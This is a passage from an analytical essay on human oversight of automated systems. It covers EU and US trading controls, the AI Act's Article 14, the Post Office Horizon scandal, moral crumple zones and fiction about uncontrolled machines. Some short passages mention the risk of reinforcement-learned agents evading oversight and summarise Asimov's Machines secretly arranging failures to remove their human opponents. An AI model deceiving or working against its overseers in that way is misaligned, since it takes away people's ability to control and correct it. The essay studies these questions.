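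ESMA requires the limits to work as hard blocks, which a trader can't override even with a colleague's consent. Changing a limit requires a review that involves risk and compliance staff. Traders must not split an order to get around a block, and firms must check both the original order and its pieces. Firms may also add soft blocks. Citigroup's trader had overridden hundreds of warnings with one click, and ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order's details again.

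The second person watching must be independent. The head of the trading desk doesn't qualify, and neither does the IT department, because it lacks the power to challenge a trader. Firms must also test how staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A similar requirement for Waymo's hotline could have helped San Francisco's dispatchers.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), known as RTS 6, defines the emergency stop, or "kill switch", as the ability to cancel unexecuted orders. This is narrower than the name suggests because it leaves the trading program running, but the regulation also requires a process for an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary.

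A firm remains fully responsible for an algorithm it buys from someone else. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects the firm to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions, but it leaves open how detailed an explanation has to be. ESMA's position goes further than that of the Financial Markets Standards Board, which expects practical limits on how fully complex models can be explained.

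### The American and Indian rules

The main American rule on market access is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital broke in 2012. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether a person or a program creates an order. The broker's controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, along with orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must manage these controls directly and exclusively, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

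Rule 15c3-5 is much less detailed than RTS 6. It requires "reasonably designed" controls but does not set a five-second deadline for alerts or a fixed volume for stress tests, or expressly require a kill switch. Brokers can therefore suit the controls to their business, but weak controls are harder to identify before they fail. A chief executive who must certify the controls, however, has a strong personal reason to ask whether they work. A serious annual review should find gaps like Knight's unconnected position limit.

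India has separate rules for "black box" algorithms, at least when retail investors use them. In a February 2025 circular, the Securities and Exchange Board of India distinguished algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce from those whose logic is hidden. Providers of hidden algorithms must register as research analysts and keep a research report on each one. If an algorithm's logic changes, the provider must register it again.

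This rule mainly targets secrecy. Even a simple formula counts as a black box if the seller won't reveal it. The rule is harder to apply to a program that retrains itself every night. The provider would need a new registration every day if each retraining counted as a change in logic, but if none did, the registered report could soon stop matching the program in use.

### American infrastructure

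American rules mostly regulate AI in infrastructure indirectly, through rules for the infrastructure. NERC's mandatory reliability standards apply to a grid operator's monitoring regardless of what software it uses. One of them, adopted after the 2003 blackout, requires operators to have a separate monitor that notifies them if their alarm program fails. Such a monitor would have directly addressed the problem at FirstEnergy, where operators didn't know their alarm program had failed.

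A 2018 federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computers and other automated systems and to prepare emergency plans. The law was not written for AI, and a utility could comply without examining how a learned model might fail. States, including California, set many of the operating rules for robotaxis.

This approach avoids arguments about whether a program counts as AI. But it covers only the dangers that regulators in each sector have thought of, and they often think of them after an accident.

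### An agent that trades overnight

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. An investment firm in Amsterdam has an AI agent that reads the news and trades share-index futures on a European exchange from 1 am. At 2:10 am, a report of a peace deal appears, and the agent starts buying €200,000 of futures every two seconds, or €6 million a minute. The report turns out to be false, and the price falls by 2% before the firm can sell.

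The firm has set an alert to trigger when the position reaches €10 million, which happens after 100 seconds. The alert arrives five seconds later, the longest delay RTS 6 allows. The firm's throttle can also disable the agent after 150 trades, and the agent then stays off until an authorised member of staff switches it back on.

| What happens | Position when buying stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on duty stops the agent one minute after the alert | €16.5 million | €330,000 |
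| Nobody responds, and the throttle stops it after 150 trades | €30 million | €600,000 |
| Nobody responds for 15 minutes, and there is no throttle | €100.5 million | €2.01 million |

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and the independent risk function to monitor the agent whenever it trades, even overnight. The throttle limits the damage if they are slow to react, but the firm chooses how many trades trigger it. If the firm had chosen 1,000, the agent could have bought €200 million of futures before the throttle stopped it.

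If trading were a high-risk use under the AI Act, Article 14 would require effective oversight whenever the system was in use, including at 2:10 am. The overseer would need to understand beforehand that the agent can't tell a false report from a true one. A sensible firm might then bar the agent from acting on news that only one source had reported, which could prevent the whole loss. But Article 14 doesn't require a five-second alert or a throttle, and the overseer couldn't "reverse" a completed trade. She could only sell the futures at the market price.

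RTS 6 is therefore more useful once the agent has started buying, while Article 14 could help more before its first night. Article 14 would also help more with small, persistent errors. If the agent lost €20,000 a night by relying on one unreliable website, it could lose €400,000 in 20 nights without triggering the alert or the throttle. The firm's accounts would show the losses, but someone would have to interpret the agent's records to find the cause.

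The two approaches are beginning to overlap. ESMA tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. Under the AI Act, a financial firm that uses a high-risk system, such as one that assesses borrowers' credit, meets its monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in financial law. Neither approach does much to address the wider problem Breeden raised, that several firms' agents could react to the same false report.

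### Does Article 14 ask for the impossible?

A serious objection to Article 14 is that people may not be able to understand what a system is doing, and undo it, before the harm is complete. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's oversight duties look ill-suited to agents meant to run largely without people. In their view, the Act tacitly rests on three assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each person's role is clear. All three can fail for an agent that changes its plans and uses other companies' tools. Many agents are also not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to them.

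In one test, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month, the shop had lost money. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a games console. Little money was at stake, but the losses came from a long series of decisions, so a button for overriding one output would not have prevented them.

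Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider can't trace. They also warn that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

One reply is that this is how the law is meant to work, because a provider should not be allowed to sell a high-risk system until someone can oversee it effectively.

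Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the provider build in oversight measures that suit the system's risks and autonomy, which could include automatic limits. The overseer needs a way to bring the system to a safe halt, but does not have to understand or approve every action.

This reply is convincing for traffic signals, where a safe state exists and an engineer usually has time to reach it. It is much weaker where harm is fast or permanent. A stop button would not have helped an operator in Spain during the last 32 seconds before the blackout, and stopping a trading system does not reverse the trades it has completed. Effective oversight of such systems has to consist of limits and tests set beforehand, but the Act leaves providers to work out which ones are enough. RTS 6 partly avoids this problem by specifying the limits, though its testing rules still depend on firms noticing when a learned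 program has changed.

### Do organisations comply?

Researchers have begun working out how to check compliance with Article 14, though no compliance record can exist until the high-risk duties apply. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into specific checks. It distinguishes controls, such as procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves.

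All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over at any time and that the system keeps tamper-evident records. Three of the seven concern users' consent and preferences, which would have little relevance to drivers at a traffic light. By contrast, five of the seven checks on technical robustness are tests, including deliberately introducing faults. A system could pass all the oversight checks without anyone measuring how often or how quickly its overseer notices errors. The Act does not prevent an assessor from adding such a test.

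Trading rules have a longer but mixed record. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators followed up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets by examining how firms used limits on orders. They found that most firms had built these limits into their trading and risk management. But firms often set and governed them differently, and their approaches were "not always robust". ESMA does not say how many firms fell short. Practice can differ even within one firm, as it did between Citigroup's New York and London desks.

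ESMA now expects firms to test their limits periodically and to count how often each one is triggered. A limit may never block an order because the desk is well run, or because it is set so high that almost any mistake would get through. A supervisor could find out which by asking the firm to send a deliberately absurd order through a test copy of its system.

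## Who bears the cost when oversight fails

When human oversight fails, the organisation that ran the system may pay a fine, but other people often suffer most of the harm. Overseers may take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. People affected by a decision may lose money, work or liberty and have no practical way to contest it. The public may lose a service it relies on.

The public's losses can be very large in total but hard for anyone to recover. The 2023 flight-planning failure at NATS cost only about £107 to £143 per affected passenger, even counting the airlines' share. Airlines did not owe passengers the fixed compensation that applies to ordinary delays, because an air traffic control failure is outside an airline's control, and hardly anyone would go to court over £143. Some people lose much more when oversight fails, perhaps including the San Francisco patient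 whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after meeting a stopped robotaxi.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest operator.

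One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which involved conventional automation. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of how much was left and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

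Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission recommended better control-room design but also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. That is true in a narrow sense, because the pumps would have kept the core cooler if the operators had left them alone. But designers had chosen the instruments that misled the operators, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe.

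Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system. Her evidence, a handful of accidents and the American press coverage of them, shows that crumple zones form but not how often.

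### Overseers as liability sponges

Elish also calls such operators "liability sponges". Critics of oversight laws have since built on this idea, warning that if a law requires a human overseer, an organisation may appoint one mainly to have someone to blame. Ben Green objects to oversight policies partly because they shift blame to front-line staff in this way.

The EU's AI Act does not make the overseer personally liable, since its fines apply to the provider and the deployer. But her employer can still dismiss her, and a court may apply other laws to what she did. Her risk increases when several organisations are involved, because each can blame the others, while the log records her name as the person who clicked "approve". Nannini and colleagues note that the company that provides an AI agent may have built it on another company's model, and that the two companies have different legal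 duties. A third company may then deploy the agent.

A better log would help protect the reviewer by also recording what her screen showed, how many cases she had to review and how long she had for each. If she had to approve 600 recommendations an hour, or one every six seconds, the log would be evidence against the manager who set that pace.

### When blaming an overseer is fair

An overseer can deserve blame if she had the power, knowledge and self-control that Sterz and colleagues require, and enough time to use them.

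Who bears the cost when oversight fails is often a matter of degree, as a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows. One of Uber's self-driving test cars, which used learned models to recognise objects, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

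Police found that a television programme had been streaming on the safety driver's phone. Federal investigators later concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash, or at least reduce its force, if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for not supervising its safety drivers or guarding against their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

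The operator deserved some of the blame, since she could see the road, had a working brake and chose to look away. But Uber had given one person a job that people do badly, monitoring for hours with almost nothing to do, and had removed a safeguard that might have caught her lapse. It seems wrong that she was the only one to face a criminal charge.

### Shortfalls that did not exist

In Britain, the Post Office blamed subpostmasters for false losses caused by errors in its accounting software. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office, which the government owns. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon used no machine learning.

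Subpostmasters regularly compared the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon showed. If there was less cash, the Post Office generally expected them to pay the difference. In October 2015, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch she also ran. The screen failed to clear when she confirmed the transfer, and each time she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded another £8,000. The four recorded transfers totalled £32,000, which created a false shortfall of £24,000 in the accounts.

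Most of the 555 claimants in *Bates v Post Office* were subpostmasters. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was sound to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

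In practice, only subpostmasters checked their branches' figures, but they could not see Fujitsu's error records or all the data behind a shortfall. They had an overseer's legal responsibility but lacked the information to do the job, which makes them a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

The Post Office treated Horizon's general reliability as evidence that each shortfall was real. A hypothetical calculation shows why this was a mistake. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 144,000 balances a year. If the software creates a large false shortfall in one balance in 10,000, there will be about 14 a year. If theft also causes about 14 large shortfalls a year, half of all large shortfalls will be false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

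### More than 900 convictions

The Post Office could bring criminal cases in its own name, so it was often the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence, according to the Law Gazette. Other prosecutors brought some of these cases.

Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. Her shortfall doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. To avoid prison, she pleaded guilty to false accounting, having signed off figures she knew were wrong. Seema Misra maintained her innocence and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

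Defendants could in theory show that the computer was at fault, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that they lacked the IT expertise and forensic accounting skills to find a fault. They also needed Fujitsu's records to show that a fault existed, but no one would take a request for the records seriously until they could point to a fault.

Hyde (2026) describes in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* how innocent people went to prison and others suffered bankruptcy, homelessness and family breakdown. He puts the number of suicides at seven or more. The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

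### How the subpostmasters won

Litigation gave the claimants access to records they had lacked. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the log later helped the claimants' expert identify bugs. A document that emerged during the later criminal appeals showed that a barrister had warned the Post Office in 2013 about a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported several prosecutions. The barrister said the engineer had failed to mention bugs he knew about.

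Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself against their claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, but legal costs and the investors who had funded the claim took all but about £12 million. The 555 claimants received less than £22,000 each on average. Later government schemes offered more, though Hyde describes them as slow and adversarial.

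In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. The judges found that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". Hundreds of people had still not appealed, and many wanted nothing more to do with the courts. In May 2024, months after a television drama angered the public, Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once.

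Legislatures very rarely overturn convictions, and critics feared that the Act would weaken the courts' independence. Ministers also accepted that it might clear some guilty people. Given how long individual appeals were taking and how much the Post Office had damaged the evidence, the Act was probably the lesser evil.

The Act did not cover everyone. It left in place the convictions of about 100 subpostmasters whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted with the Post Office's support. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026) reports complaints about delays in reviewing them. Another group of fewer than 30 cases involves Capture, a faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. The first has gone to the Court of Appeal, where the Post Office is opposing it. The woman convicted in that case has died,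 and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office that the Capture convictions are clearly unsafe.

### Does the law still presume that computers work?

Courts in England and Wales still presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Before 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon in its branches, and the presumption took its place.

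Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. The usual argument for presuming that it was working is practical. Thimbleby criticises the presumption in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, but acknowledges that it speeds up cases by avoiding technical arguments. Text messages, bank statements and phone records feature in many trials, and proving that every computer behind them had worked would take a long time.

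In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. It would let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable. A disputed shortfall would therefore need proof, unlike an undisputed bank statement. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited the government's own comparison with other countries. France requires a party to show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing, and India requires strict authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries were still functioning.

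Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister intended to deal with the problem through court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the part of the rules where the draft belongs. The presumption therefore still stood in autumn 2026.

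The draft would be a modest change. It is meant to encourage compliance with two existing conditions for using records as evidence, which mainly concern the information people put into a system. At Dalmellington, the subpostmistress entered the right amount and the software repeated it, so checking what she had entered would not have revealed the fault.

Shifting the burden of proof alone might not have saved the subpostmasters, because the Post Office withheld evidence and could have called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for Horizon. Defendants also needed the error log. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

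Machine learning makes the presumption harder to apply. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the presumption and the rule it replaced are outdated, because police now use systems whose outputs are only probabilities. Suppose a face-recognition program is wrong in one match out of 50. It can work as its developers intended and still identify the wrong person, so presuming that it was "operating correctly" does not show that a particular match is right. There may also be no bug for the defence to find in an error log.

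In the United States, a proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would require machine-generated evidence to meet the standards that apply to an expert witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the proposal in May 2026 and put it aside for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

### *The Black Box Society*

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that secrecy gives companies power over people who cannot examine how those companies judge them. Banks, credit-scoring firms and search engines collect more and more information about the public while revealing little about their own methods. Some hide these methods, and others use trade-secret law to avoid disclosing them. A company can also disclose a great deal in a form so complex that the important facts are hard to find.

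His chapter on finance applies this to the 2008 crisis. Banks had combined thousands of mortgages into securities so complicated that most buyers relied on credit ratings, which were based on models and data that few outsiders could check. The people who created and sold the securities were paid when the sale went through. When borrowers defaulted, sellers could say that they too had relied on faulty models, while homeowners and taxpayers bore much of the cost.

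Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which regulators or other trusted experts inspect a system in confidence. He did not want companies to publish everything, since that could expose personal data and help people cheat the system. The Horizon case supports his argument, because the error log existed all along and became useful once the claimants' expert could read it.

The main criticism of Pasquale's remedy is that seeing inside a system doesn't necessarily let anyone understand or change it. *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, develops this objection to transparency in general. ERCOT's staff, for example, could miss pricing errors in data they had full access to. The remedy therefore works best against deliberate secrecy. It helps less with a learned model that its own developers can't interpret, although an inspector could still test the model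 and read the company's internal warnings about it.

### *The Unaccountability Machine*

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes organisations in which nobody seems to have made the decision that caused the harm. He calls the arrangement that produces this an "accountability sink". Suppose an airline cancels a passenger's flight and its policy rules out a hotel room. Complaining to the employee at the desk is useless, because the employee did not write the policy and can't change it. The manager who wrote it never meets the passenger, and so never finds out how the policy affects people.

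Davies's central principle is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. He builds on the work of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied Ashby's ideas about control to organisations. Managers can't attend to everything, so an organisation has to filter the information that reaches them. An accountability sink filters out the complaints that would alert managers to problems. A sink can exist without a computer, but software makes a very good one because staff can truthfully tell a customer that the system won't let them help.

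The Post Office fits this description too. Many subpostmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. As long as the Post Office blamed each shortfall on one person's dishonesty or carelessness, it did not treat hundreds of similar complaints as evidence about the software.

The main weakness of Davies's theory is that it is hard to think of a large organisation that would count as evidence against it. He applies it to airline desks, the 2008 crisis and the rise of populist politics. The theory could also excuse people who did make decisions. At the Post Office, particular managers and lawyers chose to prosecute and to withhold documents. Holding them to account is proving difficult. Rose (2026) reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that the board advising the government on compensation worries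 that the legal profession's regulators lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

### The harm that automation prevents

These failures don't show that people would do better without automation. Elish herself notes that automation has made flying much safer, and there is similar evidence for driverless cars. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability insurance claims in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024). Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to far fewer claims than human drivers would have.

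| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Waymo also stands to benefit from the result. But even the low end of that range would be a large improvement, and it is consistent with the company's later figures on serious crashes. A city that banned the cars because of the December blackout could end up with more injuries.

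Human judgement can also be arbitrary. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. If two quotes averaged $10,000, one customer would pay $7,250 and another $12,750 for the same cover, depending on who handled the case. A formula would at least give both the same price, and an auditor could test it on thousands of cases.

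Fewer injuries overall do not help the people who are still injured, though. Someone hit by a driverless car may be better off in some respects than someone hit by a human driver, who might have no insurance or drive away. The company has money, and the car's sensors recorded the crash. But the company holds the recordings, and a victim who cannot get them could be in much the same position as a subpostmaster without the error log.

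## How fiction portrays life under systems nobody controls

Millions of people watched a television drama about the subpostmasters in January 2024, and within days the government promised to clear their names. Writers have been imagining people at the mercy of automated systems for more than a century. Their stories can't show how often such systems fail, but some describe quite precisely how people lose control of them.

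### A complaint that goes in a circle

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in small private rooms. A worldwide system called the Machine gives them air, light, food, medicine, music and conversation at the touch of a button. Its designers left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

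In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti, a lecturer on music history, starts to hear gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the fault shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee instead, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the committee refuses to answer. The Post Office's helpline staff went further, telling subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with its Horizon accounting software. In both cases, a person affected by a fault could not find out that it was widespread.

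In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the faults multiply and people get used to them, even to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. FirstEnergy had a similar weakness in 2003, when its alarm program stopped and no warning of the failure reached its operators.

By this time people have also given up their fallback, the respirators that city dwellers needed to visit the surface. The authorities abolished them years earlier, and hardly anyone objected, because such visits had come to seem pointless and rather vulgar. Late in the crisis, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, but the power station is in France. When the communication system fails, crowds ring electric bells for trains that can't come. Vashti's door still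 opens, because its simple hinge doesn't depend on the power station.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," the city's inhabitants die when the Machine fails, including Vashti and her son Kuno, who had warned her that it was stopping. Kuno believes that people living on the surface will carry on without the Machine, but Vashti expects "some fool" to start it again.

"The Machine Stops" exaggerates the loss of skill. When the British flight-planning system failed in 2023, staff could still enter some plans by hand, and the manufacturer's engineers understood the software well enough to restore it. But Forster's story convincingly shows people giving up their respirators and their understanding of the whole Machine while it still works well. An inspector who measured only the quality of the service in those years would have found nothing wrong.

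### Overriding a machine that expects it

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines direct the world economy under a law that forbids robots to harm people, and they have ended famine and unemployment. But small errors have begun to appear. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict," Machines run the world economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks their manufacturer to check them and is told that no human can. Mathematicians built an artificial brain that helped them design a more complicated one, and they repeated this step ten times to produce the Machines. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain an error in steel production, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

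In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", Machines direct the world economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that businessmen who oppose the Machines are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience would not work, because the Machine learns how far each executive tends to depart from its instructions and adjusts for it.

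Suppose the world needs 100,000 tons of steel and a director always produces 10% more than the Machine advises. The Machine can advise about 90,900 tons, and when the director adds his 10%, output meets the need. He is free to override the advice, but doing so doesn't change the result, so he lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines believe that humanity would suffer most if someone destroyed them, so they arrange small failures that cost their opponents their jobs. One opponent, Francisco Villafranca, was the engineer in charge of the canal when part of the excavation caved in. He insisted that he had followed the Machine's answer faithfully, but when officials ran his data through the Machine again, it gave a different answer. They assumed he was making excuses and offered him a lower post, and he quit. Villafranca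 is a clear example of a moral crumple zone. Like the subpostmasters, he had no reliable record of what the machine had done to support his account.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", few people suffer much, but humans do not regain control from the Machines. Stephen Byerley finds this horrible, while Susan Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because the Machines will prevent future wars.

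She admits that she is guessing, and figures in the story support a more ordinary explanation, that the Machines may be getting worse as their job gets harder. The official in charge of the Eastern Region says that waste is now less than a tenth of 1% of output, and Byerley replies that it was nearer a thousandth of 1% in the Machine's first years. The region's yeast industry has grown twenty-fold in the meantime. *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (Deseret News, 2026) likewise introduces the plot as one in which the Machines "are starting to glitch". On Calvin's theory, though, a mistake is a sign of the Machines' wisdom, so it is hard to see what mistake could count against them, and an overseer who reasoned that way would never intervene.

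### One wrong letter

In Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), a misprint leads to the wrong man's death without any intelligent machine being involved. An office worker swats a bug, which falls into a typewriter and changes "Tuttle" to "Buttle" on a form, according to the plot summary in Washington State University's *Brazil*. The government wants Harry Tuttle, who repairs air-conditioning ducts without doing the paperwork. Instead, the security police break into Mr Buttle's home, take him away and give his wife a receipt.

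In the film *Brazil*, the Ministry of Information runs on forms, and nobody from typist to police checks whether a mistaken arrest order makes sense. The ministry eventually recognises the mistake but treats it as a paperwork problem. Pauline Kael's review, *Brazil (1985)*, describes how a lowly clerk, Sam Lowry, goes to deliver a "refund" to the arrested man's widow. Lowry had no part in the arrest and can't answer for it. Dan Davies would call this an accountability sink, because the person who faces the widow can change nothing.

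Sam later learns that his friend Jack was responsible for the mix-up. Jack ends up torturing Sam. Sam seems to escape to the mountains with the woman he loves, but he has lost his mind and only imagined the escape. Nobody regains control of the system, and the officials never show much interest in correcting the process that killed Buttle.

A confusion of names also caused the British flight-planning failure, but that software detected an impossible result and disconnected itself. The ministry in *Brazil* has no such check, although a police officer could have caught the error by asking Buttle who he was.

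### A novel about the Flash Crash

Robert Harris's thriller *The Fear Index* (2011) takes place on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash. Its main character, Alexander Hoffmann, is a physicist who once worked at CERN and now runs a hedge fund in Geneva, according to The Complete Review. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance* describes his invention, VIXAL-4, as a machine-learning algorithm that analyses large amounts of data and trades automatically.

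In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index*, the trading program VIXAL-4 looks for signs of fear in company reports and the news. Harris said in an interview that real traders had done this before him, according to Commonweal's *Fear Factor*. The plot becomes more fanciful when the program escapes the control of its creator, Hoffmann, and threatens to crash the world's stock markets. By the final chapter, the firm's slogan describes a future company that will have no workers or managers and will be "alive". Jonathan Davis compared the book to *Frankenstein* in his *Spectator* review. Harris admits to "Gothic flights of fantasy" in his acknowledgements, according to a *Financial Times* review that Penguin quotes.

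Of the four works, this novel comes closest to depicting a modern opaque system, because its program learns its own strategy. But it blames the Flash Crash on a rogue intelligence, a cause that investigators did not find. A reader who knows the crash mainly from the novel might worry about such an intelligence and overlook the ordinary stop orders that triggered one another.

### Hopes, fears and control

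*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts their portrayals of AI into four hopes, each with a parallel fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
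| Dominance: AI gives people power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control. For example, people welcome a machine that does all the work as long as they can still direct it or do without it. Forster's characters have ease and gratification, but they have become so alienated from one another that Vashti is reluctant to meet her own son in person. Hoffmann seeks power over the market but ends up facing something like an uprising.

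*Brazil* fits the scheme badly because its characters neither hope for nor fear an intelligent machine. Yet it resembles the documented failures more closely than the other three works do. If public debate centres on these four fears, people could therefore overlook the danger of an ordinary error that every office passes along.

A catalogue of stories can't show what audiences believe. *Scary Robots* describes a survey that asked members of the public to evaluate eight claims about AI drawn from Cave and Dihal's scheme. Such a survey can reveal which hopes and fears people share, but not whether they got them from fiction, the news or their own jobs. Researchers could better test a story's influence by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their views with those of people who hadn't seen it.

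*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but that fiction also lets the public examine fears and dismiss unfounded ones. It may also win a fair hearing for fears that first seemed far-fetched. These effects are plausible, but the paper does not measure them.

### Did a television drama change the law?

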